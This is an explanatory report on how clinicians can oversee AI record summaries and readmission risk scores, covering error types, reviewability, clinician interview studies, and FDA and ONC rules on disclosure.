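# What clinical AI must show so that clinicians can oversee its summaries and risk scores

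## What the modules produce and what clinical oversight means

A clinical AI module is a software function, often inside a hospital's electronic health record, that gives clinicians one kind of output about a patient. Two kinds of module are now common. A record summariser condenses a patient's notes, letters and test results into a short text. A risk score uses a fixed set of values, such as age and blood results, to estimate the probability of an event, such as readmission within 30 days. Both produce errors, and hospitals rely on the clinician who receives the output to catch them. This is usually what people mean by clinical oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". It can work only if the clinician has a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a fluent paragraph or a percentage alone provides very little help with that.

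### How widely hospitals use them

Summarisers are generative AI, which creates new text, images or audio. Risk scores come from predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive AI as the use of statistics and machine learning to classify people or score their risk.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the newest national figures for the United States, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. About 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. For predictive AI, 70% used it to estimate risks for inpatients and 59% to identify high-risk outpatients, with readmission risk given as the questionnaire's example of the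 outpatient use. Hospitals answered a separate question about uses, which is probably why the 70% is a point above the total for predictive AI. Summaries were less common: 34% of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, 33% to summarise charts for nurse handovers, and 26% to summarise charts when patients arrived from another place of care. The most common use overall, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, rather than summarising existing records.

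The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into the electronic record nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but this overstates the growth somewhat because the 2024 figure covers only built-in generative AI.

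One respondent per hospital filled in these surveys, so the percentages don't show how often clinicians open the tools. Epic, whose record system just over half of the surveyed hospitals use, gave its own count for one tool when it launched a new charting tool in February 2026. It said its chart summariser, Insights, was used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025 (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*).

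### One patient, two modules

An invented patient, aged 74, is going home after a hospital stay for heart failure. The patient takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital's summariser lists apixaban as "stopped", but according to the notes, the team held it for a procedure and then resumed it. The summary also omits a penicillin allergy that is in the record. A second module puts the patient's risk of readmission within 30 days at 32%, against an average of 18%. That figure is based partly on a six-week-old creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function).

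A family doctor who reads "stopped" may leave the patient without protection against a stroke. A colleague who sees no allergy listed may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The effect of the old creatinine is harder to judge without repeating the test, because kidney function can shift within days during treatment for heart failure and a new result might raise or lower the score.

### How a summariser produces its text

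A summariser runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The surrounding software gathers material from the record, adds a written instruction (the prompt) and passes both to the model. Products differ in what they gather. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* page describes an assistant of that name, still in testing in January 2026, that searches notes, images and scanned documents across the chart and links to them in its answers' citations. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) examines a cancer-care app that uses a narrower set of data: medications, symptoms, weight, vital signs, mood and the patient's own journal entries.

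The model handles all this as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, adds one of the more likely tokens to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the summary ends. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* describes this as predicting the most probable continuation of the prompt.

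When the text about the invented patient reaches "Apixaban was", the model assigns probabilities to "held", "stopped", "resumed" and thousands of other tokens. The notes in the prompt raise the probability of words that fit them. The model's training also affects the probabilities, and in its training texts doctors very often stop anticoagulants before a procedure. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, written for a different field, notes that a model given the source text may still fall back on other learned patterns and introduce errors. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the record. A developer can add that comparison as a further step, but it will have errors of its own.

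The missing allergy is a different kind of error. A summary is meant to leave out nearly everything in the record, but the allergy should have been kept. Omitting it creates no false sentence for a reader to notice.

Clinicians encounter both kinds of error in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written feedback on summaries from a tool that is spreading across the country. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations (content the model made up). One summary changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The group was small, and omissions are easy to miss, so if anything the feedback undercounts them.

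*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found hallucinations and omissions in summaries of 100 emergency visits, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, so it is better evidence about the types of error than about how often they occur today.

### How a risk score computes a probability

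A conventional prediction model does no writing. In a common form, logistic regression, developers take the records of past patients whose outcomes they know and fit a weight to each input, choosing the weights that make the outcomes that really happened as probable as possible. For a new patient the software multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to a constant. That gives a sum, z, and a formula turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

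p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an example with invented numbers, the readmission model starts from z = −1.52, which alone gives a risk of 18%. The patient's earlier admissions add 0.30, age adds 0.17 and a raised creatinine adds 0.29. This brings the sum to −0.76, which the formula converts to a risk of 32%. With a typical creatinine, the sum would have been −1.05 and the risk 26%. The calculation is the same whether the laboratory measured the creatinine this morning or six weeks ago. More complex models, such as large collections of decision trees, replace the weighted sum with something harder to follow, but they also turn a set of inputs into a number.

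The 32% risk is harder to call wrong than "Apixaban stopped", which conflicts with a note that anyone can open. No note contains the patient's true risk, and a patient who stays well at home for 30 days does not show that the 32% was wrong, because about 68 in every 100 such patients should stay well. The proper test is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of patients given a 30% risk, for example, about 30% should have the outcome. Establishing this takes hundreds of patients, so a clinician at the bedside cannot detect bad calibration. The clinician can discover that an input is out of date, or that the score takes no account of something important, such as the patient having nobody at home.

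### Explaining an output and checking it

Developers often respond to worries about oversight by adding explanations. Most of these are post-hoc explanations, produced after the output by a separate method or a further request to the model. One example is a line under the risk score that reads "creatinine added 6 points". Another is the summariser's answer when a clinician asks why apixaban appears as "stopped". The model might reply that the team discontinued anticoagulation before the procedure. It generates that reply through the same next-token process as the summary, and the reply may have little to do with what led to the word "stopped".

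Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. In the worked example, "creatinine added 6 points" is faithful: put a typical creatinine into the formula and the risk drops from 32% to 26%. A line that put the whole increase down to age would be unfaithful. (Evaluators of summaries sometimes use the word differently. Ahmad and colleagues asked clinicians to rate "faithfulness" in the sense that a summary draws no inferences beyond the data.)

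The faithful explanation describes the calculation accurately, but it does not help the clinician notice that the creatinine is six weeks old. A date printed beside the value would help, even though it explains nothing about the model. The date improves reviewability, the property of an output that lets its intended user discover an error in it, in the time available, using information other than the model's own assurance. In the summary, a link from "apixaban stopped" to the note that records the restart would have the same effect, since a clinician who followed it would see the contradiction at once.

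The definition includes "in the time available" because a clinician could always find the errors by reading the whole record, but then there would be no reason to have a summary. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a review of the literature up to August 2024, put the time saved by using summaries to get to know a patient's record at around 20%. At that rate, a clinician who used to spend ten minutes on a record now spends eight. Unless the estimate already includes some checking, any check that takes longer than two minutes wipes out the gain, and busy clinicians will skip it.

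Clinicians may skip the check anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite better information, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a doctor might restart apixaban on Tuesday but sign a summary on Thursday that lists it as "stopped", or order amoxicillin without opening the allergy list because the summary shows no allergy. Researchers study this bias by planting errors in a module's output and counting how many clinicians miss them.

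Scott and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can summarise records more accurately than clinicians do. A clinician who has opened fifty sound summaries in a row also has decent grounds for trusting the next one, so this trust should not be mistaken for laziness. Distrusting every output would be no better, because clinicians would then reject correct outputs along with faulty ones. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

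### Who does the overseeing

People who work away from the patient also take part in oversight, and they need different things from the module than the clinician does. The clinician reviews one output, usually within minutes, and can check it against the notes, the allergy list and the patient. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* assigns the duty to verify the summary to the physician. For the invented patient, that means catching the mistaken "stopped" and the missing allergy before signing, and noticing that the creatinine result is old enough to need repeating.

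The developer, often the company that supplies the record system, looks for the cause of a fault and can change the prompt, the inputs or the model. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, clinicians who tested the cancer-care summaries marked some down for dosing errors, which the investigation traced to medication information that the clinicians expected but the model had never received. They marked others down for outdated data because the screen didn't show what period the data covered. The clinicians could see that something was wrong, but finding the cause required access to the model's inputs. A feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that divides a prediction among its inputs, can also help a developer investigate, for example, whether a model depends too heavily on one laboratory value.

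A hospital committee approves the module and decides whether to keep it. The committee reviews many outputs together. For example, it can compare predicted with observed readmissions over a year of discharges, or have staff audit a few hundred summaries for missing allergies. It will not see an individual patient's summary in time to correct it. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 66% of US hospitals with predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable party. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. For evaluation or monitoring after a model goes into use, the figures were 79% and 58%. Respondents at about four in ten of these hospitals therefore did not report follow-up of most models, and a clinician there who assumes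 that somebody is monitoring the calibration of the readmission score may be mistaken.

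## Writing down what the clinician must be able to check

To specify what a clinician must be able to check, a hospital can list the ways an output can be wrong. For each one, it writes down what evidence would reveal the error, whether the clinician has that evidence, how long the check takes and what the clinician can then do. Where an answer is missing, either the module has to supply it or someone other than the clinician has to do the checking. This is more useful than writing "a clinician will review every output" into a contract, which a hospital can do without finding out whether any clinician could carry out the review.

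### Starting from the errors

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, propose a similar test. For one named reviewer with one thing to verify, they compare the reviewer's responsibility with the work of checking and the reviewer's access to evidence, available time and authority to act. A single serious shortfall can be enough to defeat the review. For example, a link to the source doesn't help a nurse who has no time to open it. An AI error or a duty to check does not count as a shortfall by itself. The idea comes from 64 public Reddit threads, and the findings on checking AI-drafted documents rest mainly on four of them, so the test is better used as a set of questions than as a measured result.

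The evidence available for checking a summary depends on who is reviewing it. In the invented heart failure case, the summary lists apixaban as "stopped", but a note records that it was restarted. The hospital doctor who signs the summary can open that note, while the family doctor may have only the summary and would have to telephone the ward.

The list of errors can start from published classifications. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* uses five categories for generated patient histories: omissions, unsupported additions, overinterpretation, reversed findings and items under the wrong heading. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes wrong values and facts about the wrong person, such as an uncle's illness attributed to the father. *CuraView* (2026) adds timing errors, such as "admitted yesterday" becoming "admitted last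 week". Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe changes that leave a summary fluent and largely accurate: a "possible drug reaction" becomes a "drug allergy", a pending test disappears, or an old medication appears as current.

These categories group errors by what happened to the text. For a specification, it is more useful to group them by the evidence that exposes them. A clinician can catch a reversed finding, a wrong dose or an overstated diagnosis by reading the source passage, so linking each summary sentence to its source helps with all three. These links don't help with omissions, because the summary has no sentence about the missing information to link from.

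A risk score's errors follow from how it works. An input can be wrong or old, an important factor may be missing from the inputs, the patient may differ from the people in the training data, or the percentages may be too high or too low for everyone. The table applies the method to both modules, using rough estimates of times for illustration.

| Error | Evidence that reveals it | Does the clinician have it? | Time for the check | What the clinician can do |
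|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: wrong status ("apixaban stopped") | The note that records the restart | Hospital doctor: yes. Family doctor: often not | Seconds with a link to the note, minutes without | Correct the line, or telephone the ward |
| Summary: omission (penicillin allergy) | The allergy list | Usually, but nothing in the text prompts a look | Seconds if the list is on the same screen. For omissions in general, as long as reading the record | Add the allergy |
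| Summary: too much certainty ("possible reaction" becomes "allergy") | The original wording | Yes, with access to the note | Under a minute with a link | Restore the doubt, ask the patient |
| Summary: old medication shown as current | Dated prescriptions, the patient's own account | Partly | A few minutes | Correct the medication list |
| Summary: relevant notes never reached the model | A list of the documents that the module used | Only if the module displays it | Seconds | Read the missing notes |
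| Score: old or wrong input (six-week-old creatinine) | The value and date of each input | Only if the module displays them, or after a search | Seconds if displayed | Repeat the test and recalculate |
| Score: important fact not among the inputs (nobody at home) | The list of inputs, a conversation with the patient | The conversation, yes. The list, only if displayed | A few minutes | Allow for the extra risk, arrange help |
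| Score: patient unlike the people in the training data | A description of those people and of who was left out | Only if the developer supplies it | Under a minute if displayed | Set the score aside |
| Score: percentages too high or too low overall | Predicted and actual readmissions for hundreds of patients | No | Months, and not at the bedside | Ask the committee for its results, report a suspicion |

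Most rows can be written as a requirement that a buyer can test on delivery, such as "the score displays the date of every laboratory value". The row on percentages that are wrong overall describes a problem that can't be solved on the clinician's screen, so the hospital committee must take responsibility for it. The specification should state who does this and how often.

If a summary contains 20 statements and each takes 15 seconds to check against its source, checking all of them takes five minutes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* cites an average of just over five minutes for reviewing a patient's chart. A summary therefore saves time only if the clinician checks a selection of its statements, and the hospital should decide in advance which ones must always be checked. Drug changes, allergies and pending results are obvious candidates.

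The last column is easy to neglect. Atiku and colleagues distinguish the authority to correct one output from the authority to get a recurring fault fixed. A doctor who changes "stopped" back to "resumed" five times in a month protects those five patients, but the module will make the same error for a sixth unless the doctor's reports reach someone who can change it.

### Comparing with a record and judging a forecast

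A summary condenses an existing record, so a clinician with access to the notes can compare the two. But notes contain mistakes and contradict one another, so a sentence in the summary can match its source and still mislead.

Whether an omission counts as an error depends partly on the reader. One physician in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* wanted a summary to mention the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes. Another complained that a summary included bunions and chicken pox when the question was about a colonoscopy. The tool used the same prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things. Clinicians can check for omissions only if the hospital has decided what a summary must contain for each use.

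A readmission score concerns the next 30 days, for which there is no record yet. Waiting to see whether the patient is readmitted barely helps. Suppose the real rate among patients like the invented one is 20%, and the module gives 32%. If the patient is not readmitted, that outcome had an 80% chance if the 20% figure is right and a 68% chance if the 32% figure is right, a ratio of only 1.18. A doctor who first thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the 20% figure a 54% chance.

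Among 400 such patients, the two figures predict 80 and 128 readmissions, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 20, so a committee with those 400 outcomes can tell which figure fits them better.

Acting on the score makes it even harder to check. If the 32% score prompts a nurse to visit the patient at home and the visit prevents a readmission, the score will look too high. The committee faces this problem too, because a hospital that responds well to its risk scores changes the outcomes it uses to check them.

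The clinician can still check what went into the score and whether it applies to this patient. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. It was used to guide the choice of initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A clinician could catch that mistake from one line on the screen stating which patients the tool is for, without any data on outcomes.

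When a module warns that a patient on the ward may deteriorate within hours, the clinician can also examine the patient. The examination doesn't show whether the percentage was right, but it gives separate evidence for deciding what to do. Readmission scores don't allow this check, because readmission happens after the patient has left. It may be to a different hospital, and the doctor who read the score may never hear about it.

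### What clinicians ask for beside a risk score

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians a high-risk score for a patient who seemed well. The clinicians wanted to know which inputs had driven the prediction, how certain it was and what changes in the patient's condition had led to it. They also wanted to know where the model might fall short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history.

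The ten clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions, for example to patients and colleagues. That need is legitimate, but it differs from detecting the model's errors, and a feature that helps with one may not help with the other. The sample was also small, and the clinicians were already familiar with clinical machine learning.

In more recent interviews, participants put greater weight on whether the model fits the patient. Mingels and colleagues spoke to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had excluded. They had trouble using the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, to decide on treatment. Some of the AI experts suggested that the software should block predictions for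 patients outside the model's scope. Clinicians were divided. Some preferred to judge the scope themselves, and they worried that colleagues would ignore pop-up warnings.

These interviews were based on the assumption that better information would lead to safer use. Some of the same researchers questioned that assumption when they reread the transcripts. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues found that clinicians' needs varied with their role and setting, and that clinicians cared more about what to do with an output than about technical transparency. They reinterpreted the same 16 interviews, so the paper adds no new evidence about how common these views are.

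Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. Participants asked for trends rather than isolated values, the patient's history and other illnesses, and some indication of certainty. The researchers also showed them two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same correct prediction. The disagreement bothered participants surprisingly little, as long as the prediction was accurate.

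Their attitude makes sense if an explanation is mainly a prompt to go and look at the patient, which is close to how 12 of the 14 described it. But they would still need to know whether the prediction was accurate. Every prediction in the interviews was correct by design, but in practice 11 of the 14 expected to build trust through repeated use, by seeing how accurate the predictions turned out to be. This is an informal version of the committee's group check, but it covers fewer patients and relies on memory, which may favour striking cases.

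The largest of these studies, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), compared three types of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Besides feature attributions, the 39 nurses and physicians saw counterfactual explanations, which showed what input changes would have brought the patient below the high-risk threshold, and rules, which listed a set of conditions sufficient to keep the patient above it.

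Participants rated their agreement that the explanation had increased their trust on a scale from −2 to +2, and the average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Thirty of the 39 preferred a short list of the most important features to a complete one. The cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* had similar preferences. They preferred a quick bar chart of contributions by default, with counterfactuals available on request for doubtful or high-stakes predictions.

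The study by Brown and colleagues isn't enough to conclude that a risk score should come with a short attribution chart. It used five cases that the model rated as high-risk and that an expert clinician had confirmed would look high-risk. Participants never had to reject a bad prediction, so we can't tell from the study whether attributions help people do that or simply make them more trusting in general. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

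Wider reviews give the same reason for caution. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found that such features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely too heavily on the AI; some found both. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis prediction models in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanations, but few that showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

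Several of the clinicians' requests match rows of the table directly. A description of the training population lets them notice when a patient doesn't belong to it, and a dated trend would show that the creatinine result is six weeks old. The table has no row for an attribution chart, because at most the chart would prompt a clinician to look one of these things up.

### What clinicians ask for in a summary

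There is less research on generated text. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review covered administration and documentation, compared with 88 on diagnosis. The clearest request so far is for a fast way to trace a statement to its source.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested an interface in which clicking on a summary sentence opens the source note and highlights the closest matching passage. The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They said that when a citation identifies only the document, finding the exact passage is what takes time. The charts were synthetic, and two of the three authors work for a company called Abstractive Health. The study measured whether participants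 liked the interface, not whether they found errors by using it.

Participants also liked being able to check only the statements that were important or unexpected. This is a sensible way to save time, but it works best for catching errors that look odd. "Apixaban stopped" is plausible for a patient who has just had a procedure, so a doctor who checks only surprising statements will not check it. This is another reason for the hospital to decide in advance which statements need checking every time.

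*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) compared what physicians expected from summaries with what they got. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight heart failure patients, using the record alone for some patients and the record plus a generated summary for others. Afterwards, all eight said they were likely or very likely to use such summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save them time. They especially valued the references to the source notes.

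The measured benefit was much smaller. Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without, which could also be due to chance. With eight physicians, the study could have missed a real saving of a minute or so, and those who relied on the summaries more did finish faster. That might be because the summaries helped, or because physicians relied on them more when the questions were easy. Either way, the physicians were much more confident of saving time than the results justified, and a hospital should not use such opinions in place of a timed test.

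Clinicians' complaints also may not reflect the errors a tool makes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians' comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations only five times. By contrast, reviewers of 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%, according to figures that Mukundan and colleagues cite. Differences in the tools, notes and definitions may explain some of the gap. Physicians who are only trying out a tool may also notice when something they were looking for is missing, but accept an invented detail that fits the story.

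One of the five hallucinations changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis. The physician commented that it was "severe" in the cardiology note and "moderate" in the summary, but the paper's discussion describes the opposite change. If the comment is right, the error made the patient seem healthier, which gives the next reader less reason to investigate.

Another 27 comments were about the limit on how much text the tool could process. In one case it could summarise only two notes. The model dated from March 2023. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but a summariser still works from whatever its software selects. A list of the documents it used would let the clinician see what was left out.

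Asking for complete summaries also has a drawback, because every additional detail takes the clinician time to read and verify. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI's summaries better than their colleagues' at avoiding important omissions. But only 40.5% agreed that the AI's summaries were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for those by clinicians.

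### Time, experience and knowledge of the patient

Whether a check is realistic can depend on the clinician, most obviously on how much time they have. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that outpatient clinicians spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments, so even a small extra check on every patient adds up. In intensive care or an emergency department, clinicians may have only moments. Tonekaboni and colleagues' participants thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but they did not want to go through them in an emergency.

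Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study thought that junior staff would benefit most from explanations, while senior clinicians would use them mainly when an output contradicted their own view. However, junior staff are less able to recognise when a plausible explanation supports a wrong prediction. For them, a check that depends on a date or a source passage is safer than one that depends on clinical intuition.

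Professional role also matters. In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' views did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so an explanation is unlikely to change it.

A clinician's knowledge of the patient probably makes the largest difference for summaries. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, family doctors used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They reviewed and adjusted nearly every draft, and almost all the doctors reported that the tool got the physical examination wrong. They could correct it from memory because they had done the examination themselves.

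A clinician who first meets a patient through a summary of several years of notes has no memory of those visits to check it against. Parambath and colleagues observe that this clinician may be unable to tell a rare but true detail from a model error. A good record of catching mistakes in visit notes is therefore weak evidence that clinicians will catch them in summaries of unfamiliar patients.

Sometimes the missing information isn't in the record either. In the discussions that Atiku and colleagues analysed, nurses and other staff said they learned whether a patient was ready to go home from bedside observation and from families, as well as from the chart. A link to a note can't provide information that nobody wrote down, so the specification has to include a way to reach someone who knows the patient.

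The hospital should therefore fill in the table separately for each intended reader, and pay particular attention to the one who knows least. For the invented patient, the doctor who restarted apixaban needs only a prompt to read the medication lines before signing. The family doctor needs the date of the restart, the wording of the note that records it and the ward's phone number.

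## Establishing what the law requires the module to show

A hospital that has listed what its clinicians need to check will want to know which items the law already requires the developer to supply. The law requires less than the phrase "human oversight" suggests, because most duties concern the model in general, such as whose data it was trained on, and few concern its output about an individual patient. The duties are also changing. An American duty to describe predictive models ends on 28 December 2026, and the European Union's rules on human oversight of AI won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

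### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, provided that it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them:

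1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a discharge summary.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

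The fourth criterion is the closest American law comes to reviewability, but a doctor may understand the basis of a recommendation and still have no way to notice that an input is wrong. The criterion also concerns the software's purpose, and a developer can meet it without measuring whether clinicians catch errors. FDA adds only that some developers may need usability testing.

To meet the criterion, FDA recommends four disclosures:

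- **Purpose.** The software or its labelling states the intended use, the intended users and the intended patients.
- **Inputs.** It lists the medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality the data must have.
- **Development and validation.** It describes in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, and for which groups the performance is untested or variable.
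- **The individual patient.** The output gives relevant information about this patient and points out what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

For the invented patient with heart failure, the doctor would learn from the first three that the readmission score is meant for adults leaving hospital, that it uses creatinine and that the developer tested it at certain hospitals. Only the fourth could show that this patient's creatinine result is six weeks old, but FDA's list of problems to flag does not include old values.

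A more helpful worked example from FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. The tool passes because, among other things, it displays the step count with the date of the measurement and warns about days with missing data. A buyer who wants a date beside every laboratory value can cite this example.

FDA also describes tools that fail. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the labelling explains its purpose, users and patients. It fails because clinicians can't see which information it took from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Showing the most influential variables seems to require feature attribution, but FDA does not name a method. Another tool, which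 ranks depression treatments using published studies, fails because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device however much information it displays. Device regulation relies more on evidence gathered beforehand, though it doesn't give the clinician any more time when the alarm sounds.

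The FDA recommends the four disclosures in guidance that isn't binding. A developer may take another approach as long as it lets the professional review the basis of the software's recommendation. A buyer therefore can't treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law, but can ask the developer what takes its place.

### Where FDA draws the line

FDA contrasts pairs of similar tools to show what it will regulate. In one pair, the first tool predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The second tool works the same way but predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and FDA does intend to regulate it. The two could use the same inputs, but a doctor has more time to think about a long-term risk than about one in the next 24 hours.

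In another pair of examples, software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for the report, including a diagnostic recommendation that a professional must review, revise and finalise. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules here either. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings or take measurements, FDA will regulate it as a device.

The tools that FDA leaves alone are not fully exempt. Each gives a single answer rather than a set of options, and FDA reads the third criterion as ruling out a specific diagnostic or treatment output. When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA uses "enforcement discretion", meaning that it chooses not to enforce the rules. The software must still meet the other criteria, including independent review, and FDA could withdraw this policy by changing its guidance. Its 2022 guidance was stricter and treated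 a risk score for a specific disease as a device function.

The radiology pair also shows that the legal classification doesn't always match how easy an output is to check. A radiologist can check a measurement by looking at the image, which may well be easier than checking a summary of ten years of notes. But image analysis counts as a device function because of its input type, regardless of what the radiologist can verify.

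It is unclear whether FDA would regulate a 30-day readmission score as a device. FDA treats software as a device if it predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and it considers that use time-critical. But it doesn't regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The invented readmission score also predicts hospitalisation, but it uses age, earlier admissions and a single creatinine result, and the team has time to plan follow-up, so it seems closer to the transplant example. The developer should be able to give the hospital its reasoning for the classification in writing.

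### The 31 source attributes and their removal

Until now, American hospitals have had another source of information about risk scores. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Its HTI-1 rule of January 2024 required developers of certified software to provide a set of "source attributes" for predictive tools by the end of that year.

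There were 31 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks. People often call the list a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

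From the start, the duty applied only to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains. A hospital that built its own readmission score, or bought one separately, was not entitled to the list.

On 26 October 2026, ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule removes the requirements for source attributes and risk management, along with the developer's continuing duty to keep both up to date.

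The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), generally takes effect 60 days after publication. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review for Congress, confirms that this date is 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027, but Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date for the source attributes. The duty remains in force until then, so a hospital can still obtain the attributes for its current tools and keep a copy.

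According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When ONC first proposed the change in December 2025, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, not just the model cards.

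Most of those who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them. Some argued that the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. TechTarget reported that the American Hospital Association opposed removing them. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned that unclear information could undermine clinicians' trust and increase liability costs. It suggested a risk-based replacement if ONC thought the existing rules needed refinement. AMIA (2026), the professional association for medical informatics, had criticised the burden and timetable of ONC's earlier rules, but it objected that HTI-5 went beyond the adjustments it had asked for.

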